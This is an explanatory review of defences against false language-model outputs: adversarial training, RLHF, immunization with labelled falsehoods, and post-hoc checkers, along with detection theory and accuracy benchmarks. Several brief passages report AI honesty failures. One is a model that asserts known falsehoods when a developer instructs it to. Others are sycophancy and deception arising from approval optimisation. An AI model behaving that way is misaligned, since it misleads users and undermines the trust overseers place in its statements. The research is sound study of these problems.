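# Four defences against false and harmful model outputs, compared by input, goal and information about truth

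## The four defences and the table that compares them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and some of their answers to questions about medicine, law, history and other subjects are false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, lists cases in which models cited court precedents that do not exist and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no company offered. The survey found that such failures had become less common by the end of 2025, but that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates.

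Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. Developers have four broad families of defence against false statements. Adversarial training alters inputs in ways that make the model fail, then trains it to behave the same on the original and altered inputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Output checking, or post-hoc detection, judges each answer after the model has produced it, without changing the model. Data-level interventions change the text the model learns from by removing some of it, marking it, choosing it more carefully or adding to it.

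*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) compares the four defences in a small table by their input, their goal and the signal about truth they receive. The table is meant to keep the defences distinct, since it is easy to credit one with what another achieves. The relevant measure is factual accuracy, the share of a model's checkable claims that are true.

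### Making a model, and where each defence acts

Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely. The prediction task does not test whether a sentence is true. If enough web pages falsely claim that vaccines cause autism, completing a sentence with that claim will sometimes count as a good prediction.

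Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or on rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning in which people choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

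Inference is the use of the finished model. By then, developers have usually built the model into a larger system, which may include web access or a filter that blocks certain inputs and outputs. An output checker runs at this stage.

Developers can make data-level interventions at either training stage, by filtering the pretraining text or by adding chosen examples during fine-tuning. The stage affects how hard a mistake is to fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer may discover a data curation failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A faulty output checker is easier to fix, because the developer can replace it without changing the model.

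Raza and colleagues draw a timeline with three stages: training, fine-tuning and inference. Adversarial training comes first, then RLHF and model immunization, then post-hoc detection. Immunization, their own proposal, is fine-tuning on a small share of false claims, each with the label "false" and a correction. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current adversarial training as a cycle in which developers look for attacks that succeed against a model, train the model to handle them, and start again when attackers find new ones. This requires a model that already works, so adversarial training has more in common with fine-tuning than with pretraining.

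The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also sorts safeguards by stage, but treats the stages as layers that can each make up for flaws in the others. Raza and colleagues use their timeline mainly to show how immunization differs from the other defences, though they too call the approaches complementary.

### False outputs and other harmful outputs

Harmful outputs have little in common. A model may abuse a user, give working instructions for a bomb, or recommend bleach as a health drink. The bomb instructions are dangerous because they are correct, so a defence that improved only factual accuracy would, if anything, make them more dangerous. Many false statements, such as a wrong birth year for a minor poet, hurt hardly anyone.

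The bleach answer, which is both false and dangerous, comes from the 2025 version of Raza and colleagues' paper. They asked a small model about the health benefits of drinking bleach, and before immunization it listed several and gave no warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies help with biological and chemical weapons as malicious use and fabricated information as a malfunction. The two differ partly in what the user wants. Someone who asks for a weapon recipe wants the harmful output, while someone who gets fabricated information about a medicine wanted a true answer.

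Developers also report on the two separately. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinates less than Sonnet 4.6 and is less sycophantic, meaning that it agrees less often with users' false beliefs. The card lists better robustness to misuse as a separate improvement. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra links new robustness training to greater resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. That result concerns what a determined user can extract from the model and does not measure how often the model is wrong about history.

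The distinction between false and harmful outputs needs care because developers use the same techniques against both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data curation, RLHF, adversarial training and content filters as safeguards, and mostly describes how they address harm: curation keeps dangerous capabilities out of a model, adversarial training teaches it to refuse, and filters block harmful inputs and outputs. Success at any of these tasks is weak evidence about false statements. Results do not even carry over reliably from one kind of harm to another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* summarises existing work as suggesting that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering builds durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or niche scientific topics does not. A developer could not filter out falsehood as if it were a field, because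 false claims occur in every subject, often on the same page as true ones.

Raza and colleagues built their table for false outputs, chiefly misinformation, meaning false claims already circulating among people. An invented court case is different because no fact-checker can have recorded it before the model makes it up. Raza and colleagues do, however, include invented citations among the language habits they want models to unlearn.

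### The table, cell by cell

The current version reads as follows.

| Technique | Input | Goal | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | perturbations | robustness | none |
| RLHF | preferences | alignment | indirect |
| Immunization | falsehoods | truthfulness | direct |
| Post-hoc detection | outputs | filtering | reactive |

Perturbations are changes to the form of an input, such as typos, paraphrases, or strings of characters that an attacker appends to a request to disrupt the model. Robustness means that the model's behaviour stays the same despite them. The table lists "none" because this training carries no information about which claims are true. Raza and colleagues observe that a model that withstands every misspelling may still endorse a false claim written without errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adversarial training as an important means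 of making models reliable, but it uses the term for a broader practice, in which developers expose a model to many kinds of challenging inputs and train it to respond suitably. Whether that practice carries information about truth depends on what the developers count as a suitable response.

The input to RLHF is people's choices between answers. Its goal is alignment, meaning behaviour that matches what people want, and truth is only part of that. Raza and colleagues call the signal "indirect" because a rater who prefers the true answer passes on some information about truth, but the choice also reflects how helpful, harmless and well written the answer seemed. They think this dilutes truthfulness. Worse, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that too much optimisation for human approval can make a model sycophantic or deceptive.

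Immunization takes as input false claims that fact-checkers have already examined and rejected. Raza and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean that the model rejects such a claim or supplies the correction. The signal is "direct" because every false claim in the training set is labelled as false, so the model does not have to infer this from a general score.

Post-hoc detection works on outputs, the model's finished answers, and its goal is to filter out the bad ones. "Reactive" means that the check begins only after the model has made the error. This entry fits its column badly because it describes when the defence acts, while "none", "indirect" and "direct" describe how much information about truth a defence has. The same entry covers a checker that compares answers with a medical database, which may have as direct a signal as immunization has, and one that responds only to a suspicious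 tone, which may have almost no signal.

The table has no row for data filtering. Raza and colleagues discuss it in their text as "data decontamination" and object that it removes particular claims without teaching the model to reject falsehoods. They may be right, but the omission leaves immunization as the only data-level intervention in the table. Immunization is an unusual example because it adds false text to the training set, when the simplest data-level approach is to delete it.

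### How the table changed, and what it was for

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2026), which its project page labels a position paper, argues for three claims. The first is that truthfulness requires negative supervision, meaning explicit examples of falsehoods labelled as false. The other two are that misinformation is a matter of language as much as of fact, and that researchers need better tests and shared collections of false claims. The table's signal column compares the four defences in terms of the first claim, and the only one marked "direct" is the technique the paper proposes.

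The May 2025 version of the table had columns for control and risk instead of the factuality signal. It also had a row for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt text in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. Poisoning is an attack rather than a defence, but including it made sense because immunization also puts falsehoods into training data. The later version dropped the row, but Raza and colleagues still warn in the text that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison". They ask developers to store the false claims separately and to record where each one came from and how they used it.

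An appendix to the 2025 version contained a longer comparison, and its line on each technique's relation to truthfulness appears to be the source of the signal column. That line listed adversarial training as having no direct relation to truthfulness, RLHF as having an indirect one, and immunization as having an explicit one. It described post-hoc filtering as "external enforcement" that left the model's own truthfulness unchanged. This is a better description than "reactive" because it places the information about truth in the checker rather than the model.

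The same appendix graded the techniques for robustness to misinformation. Immunization got "high", RLHF "moderate", adversarial training "low" and post-hoc filtering "variable". These grades are the judgement of people who were arguing for immunization. The current version reports three experiments, on the effect of immunization in four models, its transfer between subjects and the dose, but none compares it with another defence. The ranking could still be right, but it would need other evidence.

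### One false claim under each defence

Raza and colleagues use the claim that vaccines cause autism as their first example. A user might ask a model whether this claim is true, and the model might reply that some experts believe so.

- In adversarial training, developers would misspell the question, rephrase it or add junk to the end, and train the model to answer as it did before. Unless someone had corrected the original answer first, the model would now give the false one more dependably.
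- In RLHF, raters would see this reply next to one that says no, and training would move the model towards whichever they chose. On so well-known a claim most of them would probably choose correctly.
- A data filter would delete pages that assert the claim before the model learned from them. A crude one might also delete pages that quote the claim in order to refute it.
- Immunization would present the claim with its label and a correction, and train the model to give the correction.
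- An output checker would let the model write its reply, then block it, edit it or flag it before the user relied on it. The model would be just as likely to write the same thing next time.

The reply is harder to check than it looks because "Some experts believe" claims very little. The phrase is common in misinformation, and Raza and colleagues describe it as one of six such patterns. A checker that takes the sentence literally has to decide whether any expert holds the belief, and one or two probably do. But the user comes away thinking that the question is open.

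## What it means for a defence to carry information about truth

A defence can catch some false statements without responding to truth. Misinformation is often emotive, so a filter that deletes emotive sentences will delete some misinformation, along with many emotive but true sentences. Testing whether a defence responds to truth requires two answers that match in style, length and confidence and differ only in whether they are true, such as "Marie Curie died in 1934" (true) and "Marie Curie died in 1943" (false). A defence's factuality signal is whatever makes it treat the true answer differently from the false one.

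The emotive filter lets both sentences through, so it carries no information about which is true. Adversarial training on misspelled questions doesn't either, because it reinforces whichever date the model already gave. In RLHF, a rater who knows the date or looks it up will prefer 1934, but a rater who does neither has no basis for choosing, because the answers are otherwise alike. Immunization teaches the difference directly only if its training set includes the false date, which is unlikely for a claim that no fact-checker has had reason to examine. An output checker with a biographical database can look the date up.

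One pair proves little, since a filter that blocked answers at random would sometimes get it right. The test needs many pairs and a consistent difference in the right direction. The source of the difference also matters, because it determines when the signal will fail. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from a model and treats agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. It might well pass the Curie test, because a model whose training text often gives the right date will tend to repeat it, whereas a guessed date will vary. But the signal then depends on the training text. Where that text repeats a popular misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, and the detector will treat the answer as accurate.

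### Directness, timing, coverage and reliability

A factuality signal has four properties that are easy to confuse. Directness is whether the signal concerns truth itself or a broader judgement that includes truth. Timing is whether the defence acts before or after the model produces an error. Coverage is the range of claims that have a signal, and reliability is how often the signal is correct for those claims.

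| Defence | Directness | Timing | Coverage | Reliability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on misspelled questions | none | before | none | – |
| RLHF | indirect | before | whatever raters compare | what raters know or look up |
| Immunization | direct | before | claims in the training set, and any to which the lesson transfers | fact-checkers' verdicts, and how well the model learns them |
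| Checker with a medical database | direct | after | claims that the database settles | the database, and matching each claim to the right entry |
| Checker for suspicious tone | none | after | none | – |

In the table by Raza and colleagues, "reactive" describes only when a defence acts, so a checker can be both reactive and direct, like the one with the medical database. Acting late has an advantage, because the checker can test the exact claim and use evidence that appeared after the model's training ended.

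Wider coverage often comes with lower reliability. Professional fact-checkers are careful but slow, and Raza and colleagues had 1,611 fact-checker verdicts to train on. Ordinary raters can compare answers on almost any subject, including many they know very little about.

### Accuracy and its neighbours

Honesty differs from factual accuracy because an honest model asserts only what it otherwise treats as true. A model that repeats a misconception from its training text is inaccurate but not dishonest. A model can also assert something it knows to be false. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's instruction to assert a known falsehood if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Teaching the model more facts would not solve this problem, because it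 already knows the statement is false.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated if it reports low confidence.

Faithfulness to a source means agreeing with the text, whether or not the text is right. If a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly dates Curie's death to 1943, a faithful summary reports that the article gives 1943. A defence against falsehoods could cause harm here by making the model correct a text it was only supposed to report.

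Harmlessness is even less closely tied to truth. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, treats toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness as separate things to measure. It suggests RLHF to filter toxic content, adversarial training against manipulation, and better pretraining data to reduce hallucinations. By this account, the main defence of factual accuracy is better pretraining data, which has no row of its own in the table by Raza and colleagues.

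Developers' tests make similar distinctions. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview groups honesty and hallucinations together but has separate tests for factual hallucinations, questions with false premises, and hallucinations about the input. It also includes MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says elsewhere.

### Hard cases

A sentence in a short story is not a claim about the world, so it doesn't count for or against a model's factual accuracy. A checker that flags a talking horse in a story as false is making a mistake. Claims about fiction, however, can be true or false. Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in the stories, so a model that gives his address as 212B has made a factual error.

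**Contested claims.** Building a matched pair requires knowing which answer is true. Where experts disagree, a defence can still carry information about the state of the debate ("most studies find a small effect"), but its signal about the disputed claim depends on whether the labeller chose the correct side. Raza and colleagues recommend that training sets concentrate on clearly discredited falsehoods and that contested claims receive additional human oversight. This protects reliability but leaves out many of the questions people most want help with.

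Claim-by-claim checking passes statements that are true but misleading. One pattern that Raza and colleagues list is suggesting a cause through timing, as in "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased". The sentence may be literally true, and a wave of infection could explain the deaths, but the reader will probably conclude that the vaccine killed people. To catch this, a checker would have to write out the implied claim and check that too, and people will disagree about what a sentence implies.

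Answering **"I don't know"** makes no claim about the question, so it leaves factual accuracy unchanged. A model that correctly answers one question in a thousand and declines the rest has perfect factual accuracy but is nearly useless. Any report of accuracy should therefore include how often the model answers.

### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues ask what kind of examples a detector needs to tell whether a model hallucinates. They adapt a setting that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a learner might identify a language from examples. Here a "language" is a set of statements, and each candidate language contains everything true in one possible world. There may be infinitely many candidates, but they must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One candidate, K, is the actual truth, but the detector does not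 know which one. G is the set of all statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.

The detector then plays a game against an adversary. At each step, the adversary shows it one more true statement, in any order, but must eventually show every member of K. The detector may query whether particular statements belong to G, and then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some finite step onwards, even if it cannot identify when it has reached that step.

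In their example, the statements are whole numbers. Candidate 1 is the set of multiples of 1 (all whole numbers), candidate 2 is the set of multiples of 2, and so on. The truth is candidate 2, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3, 9 and 15, are odd. The detector is given only even numbers, such as 8, 14 and 2. Every even number fits both candidate 1 and candidate 2, so no number of these examples can rule out candidate 1, under which the multiples of 3 would also be true.

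A detector can succeed on this collection. Karbasi and colleagues state that none can, but this slip does not affect their theorems. The detector can guess that the truth is the set of multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Every member of K eventually appears, so 2 does too, and the guess is right from then on. The detector can also check whether the model produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it will find the 3.

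A different collection defeats every detector. Let the candidates be the set of all even numbers and the finite sets {2}, {2, 4}, {2, 4, 6} and so on, and let the model be able to produce every even number. The adversary shows 2 repeatedly. If the truth is {2}, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary shows 4, then repeats 2 and 4 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds 6, and so on. If this continues for ever, the detector sees every even number, so the truth is the full set and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

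The general theorem is that detection from true statements alone is possible for exactly those collections in which a learner could identify K in the limit. One half of the proof is straightforward, because a detector that has identified K can look for statements in G that lie outside K. For the other half, Karbasi and colleagues turn a detector into an identifier. They discard every candidate that lacks one of the true statements seen so far. This eventually removes any given candidate that lacks part of K, but it leaves the ones that contain all of K and more. So they run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model, and it detects hallucination in those that contain statements outside K. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification, and there are few of them.

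Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector also receives labelled false statements. Suppose the adversary lists every statement, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far. It eventually catches any model that hallucinates, because one of the model's false statements will appear in the list, and it never raises a false alarm.

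### How far the theorems reach

The proof of the positive result is short because the labels supply all the information about truth. The detector only has to wait until someone labels a false statement that the model can produce, and does not learn what false statements have in common. A developer with a few thousand labelled falsehoods, however, has to hope that the model or checker generalises from them. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

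Karbasi and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the model receives no prompts, each statement is either true or false, the examples contain no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They argue that these assumptions strengthen their negative result, since a task that is impossible in ideal conditions is unlikely to become possible in worse ones. But the assumptions weaken the positive result, which depends on perfect labels and unlimited time.

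The negative result concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, across a possibly infinite set of outputs. The theorem does not show that checking individual answers, as output checkers do, is impossible. In this setting, a detector can call an answer false until that answer appears among the true statements. In the limit the detector will be right, although no user could wait that long.

Karbasi and colleagues read their results as theoretical support for RLHF because they take human feedback to supply negative examples. Raza and colleagues agree that negative examples are necessary, but argue from this that RLHF is not enough. The theorem assumes labels that mark particular statements as true or false, whereas a rater's choice between two answers only ranks them. Both answers may be true or both false, or the rater may have rejected a true answer because it was curt. Ordinary preference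 data therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, so Raza and colleagues have the better argument on this point. RLHF would come closer to meeting the condition if raters marked individual claims as true or false.

The theorem does not directly support immunization either, because it concerns a detector that evaluates a model from outside. Experiments are needed to determine how training on labelled falsehoods affects a model.

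### Grades of guarantee

A guarantee is a statement about error proved under stated assumptions. Developers often have no proof, only a measured error rate.

| Grade | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every input in a set | No change of up to two letters in the question alters the answer | whether the answer was true; all other changes |
| Probability bound | With 90% probability, every claim left in the answer is true | which answers are the exceptions; questions unlike those used to set the bound |
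| Result in the limit | After finitely many steps, the detector is always right | how many steps |
| Measured rate | The model rejected 158 of 200 false claims | performance on anything outside the test |

The proof in the table covers every input, but it shows that the output stays the same, not that it is true. Conformal filtering removes claims from an answer if they score below a threshold set on checked examples. It gives a probability bound that does concern truth, but the bound is an average, so it can hold overall even if the filter does worse on law than on geography.

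Raza and colleagues measured the rate in the table on one immunized model, Mistral-7B. The 200 claims were not a random sample of all false claims, because fact-checkers choose what to examine. Even with a random sample of that size, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

### How researchers measure accuracy

TruthfulQA's 817 questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which are only one source of error. The benchmark has been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its answers.

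Tests such as SimpleQA Verified use short factual questions whose answer is a name, date or number that a grader can mark right or wrong. These answers are easy to score, but people often want longer ones, which researchers score claim by claim. FActScore, for example, splits a text into single claims and computes the share that a reference source supports. This is close to the definition of factual accuracy, except that it counts a true claim as an error if the reference does not contain it.

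The remaining approach is to present a false claim and see whether the model rejects it. Raza and colleagues think this measures a different ability from knowing facts. A model might correctly answer that the earth is round and still write an argument that it is flat when someone asks for one.

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of short factual questions on business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Many older tests score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing.

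The "hallucination rate" reported by Artificial Analysis (2026) is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. In September, the reported rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 72.6%. The model got 67.2% of the questions right, so the rate applies only to the remaining 32.8%, and about 24% of all its responses were wrong.

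| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about 87% |

The shares of wrong answers, the last column and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures. The last column comes closest to measuring factual accuracy. It fell slightly from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even though the share of questions answered correctly rose, because the newer model guessed more. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own tests of Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. When Artificial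 Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in July, its share of right answers was 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to November 9, broke this pattern and has the highest net score so far, 67. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra led with 44 before the test changed in October 2026. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the rise, since Artificial Analysis found that 86 models did almost equally well on the public and private questions.

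Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third with 8%, and another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first on the old version with 1%. A small model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. For example, if it gets 50 of 1,000 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 940, its hallucination rate is about 1%, but it fails to help 95% of the time.

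The questions behind these figures are deliberately hard and test what a model can recall, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. Results also vary widely between tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. On a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong 12.1% of the time.

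Two recent journalistic tests of how chatbots handle false claims had different results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using questions built from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation.

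The choice of claims may explain part of the difference, since a long-running propaganda story has usually attracted many rebuttals and a new fake image has none. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the models gave Full Fact false answers both before and after it published correct verdicts online.

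## Adversarial training: the same answer when the wording changes

Most tests of factual accuracy ask each question in only one wording. People may ask for the same fact formally, in slang or with spelling mistakes, and a model may get only some of these versions right. Adversarial training reduces such differences. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and their original formula shows which part of the method can carry information about truth.

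### The min-max objective

A change to an image that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training against such changes as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture of a handwritten 7, and y is its correct label, "7". θ is the model's weights, δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives y a low probability.

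The inner search (the "max") holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. It starts from a random allowed change, moves in a direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into S if it falls outside, and repeats. The outer update (the "min") then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly. For small colour photographs the figure was 46%.

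The same arithmetic applies to a question. Suppose the target y is "1934", the year Marie Curie died, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording, 0.6 under another and 0.2 under a third. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. The inner search picks the third wording because it has the highest loss, and the outer update makes "1934" more likely under that wording.

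### Allowed changes to text

Researchers can change an image slightly by making a pixel a little brighter. Words don't vary continuously like this, so researchers have to decide what counts as a small change to a sentence. Spelling changes are easy to define (up to two letters, say), but they cover little of the variation in how people ask things. Paraphrases cover much more, but someone has to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, treat two questions as equivalent if each entails the other, and use a language model to judge whether they do.

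Another approach, latent adversarial training, changes the numbers inside a language model instead of writing new sentences. The model turns each piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms it through a series of layers. Researchers can alter these numbers much as they would alter pixels. The inner search looks for a change of limited size that makes an unwanted answer likely, and the outer update trains the model to give the wanted answer anyway.

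Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted this method to paraphrases. They found that the most damaging paraphrases tend to lie further from the original question in the model's internal vectors, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Their inner loop therefore makes the nudge as large as possible while keeping the loss on the target answer close to its original value. This limit on the loss is a proxy for preserving the question's meaning. The outer loop then trains the model with the nudge in place.

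Fu and Barez tested adversarial training on 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, using another model to compare the answers with GPT-4's. On the worst wording of each request, Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 1.99% after adversarial training and 1.44% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, was 32.44% with either method. A higher score was unlikely because the target answers were the highest-rated ones in a preference dataset, not checked facts.

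*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines consistency training as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. It involves no search for a worst case. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to plain prompts, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompts contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option. They also tried training the model to match its internal vectors instead of its words.

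### Where truth can enter

Raza and colleagues list the factuality signal of adversarial training as "none". This entry is correct only if neither the changes to the input nor anything else in the training carries information about truth.

The first premise is almost right, since a typo can occur as easily in a question the model answers correctly as in one it gets wrong. Irpan and colleagues' prompts are an exception. The user in them always prefers a wrong option, so writing them requires an answer key. A model might learn from these prompts to distrust whatever the user suggests, which would improve its answers on this training set but worsen them whenever a user was right.

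The second premise fails whenever the target answer is a checked fact. The loss includes y, so every update moves the model towards it. If the target is "1934", training makes this true date more likely and "1943" less likely for every wording the search finds. The same procedure would make the false date just as robust if "1943" were the target.

| Target answer | Example | Information about truth |
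|---|---|---|
| A checked fact | "1934", from an answer key | direct, for the questions in the key |
| A highly rated answer | Fu and Barez | indirect |
| The model's own answer to a plain prompt | Irpan and colleagues | none |

The adversarial step spreads an answer across more wordings. The information about truth comes from the labels, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts would supply it too. The table is therefore a fair description of the adversarial step, but a less fair one of the whole technique, which needs target answers and in its original form used correct ones.

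Consistency training can raise accuracy even without a truth label. If a model is right more often on plain prompts than on cluttered ones, copying its plain answers will correct some errors. Irpan and colleagues found that in two of their models, accuracy rose slightly, by about two standard errors, even on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But where the plain answer is false, the model learns to repeat it on cluttered prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports that Africa and Mani (2026) showed consistency training can also worsen forms of misalignment that a model already has.

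The limiting case is a model that answers "1943" to all four of these questions:

- In what year did Marie Curie die?
- When did Marie Curie pass away?
- What was the year of Marie Curie's death?
- Marie Curie died in which year?

If the model gives the same wrong answer to all four questions, consistency training has nothing to correct, because the answers already match. Now suppose that the model answers "1943" to the first question and "1934", the correct year, to the other three. If the developers use the first question as the plain prompt, successful training will lower the model's accuracy on the four from 75% to zero.

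### How much rewording changes the answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on ordinary paraphrases. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, discarding any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks of its meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' output, so that only the wording could change an answer.

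Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA's short factual questions right in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, its grade (right, wrong or not attempted) depended on the wording. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across paraphrases, yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

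*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. Those changes would matter to a hospital even if overall accuracy stayed the same, because each answer concerns one patient.

Faghih and colleagues also found a model close to the limiting case. Llama-3.1 8B received the same grade under every wording for about 96% of the SimpleQA questions, which made it far more consistent than GPT-4.1, but it got only 0.9% of them right. It mostly declined to answer rather than giving false answers.

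Paraphrases selected to make a model fail cause more errors. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it failed on a rewording that a judge model considered equivalent. These are the results for TruthfulQA with the more effective of the paper's two paraphrasing models.

| Model | Right on the original wording | Of those, wrong on a single rewording | Of those, wrong on at least one of five |
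|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.5% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | 55.1% | 87.0% |

The losses overstate the fall in overall accuracy because Yu and colleagues started only from correct answers, so they did not count wrong answers that became right after rewording. Even without such gains, GPT-5's 6.2% loss would lower its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

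*The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found large effects on TruthfulQA, but its evidence is weaker. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for factual errors, and rewording raised the average from 2.94 to 4.78 for GPT-4o and from 2.45 to 4.13 for Gemini 2.0. The reworded questions scored only 0.66 for similarity to the originals, where identical questions score 1 and random ones scored 0.07, so some of the extra errors may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question. Supplying GPT-4o with search results did not help, as it still scored 4.80 on the reworded questions.

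Sharma and colleagues measured whether models stay faithful to a text supplied with the question. Across five commercial models and two ways of searching for rewordings, 10–40% of faithful answers became unfaithful on a broad set of questions, and 35–70% did on FaithEval, where the supplied text is deliberately false. These figures are not rates of factual error, because a model that stopped following the false text and gave the true answer would count as a failure on FaithEval.

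GPT-5, the strongest model in these studies, dates from 2025, and newer models probably answer short factual questions more consistently. Faghih and colleagues found that consistency improved with size within the Qwen 3 family and when the models reasoned at length before answering. But Sharma and colleagues found no general trend with size, so improvement may be slower when a model must rely on a supplied text.

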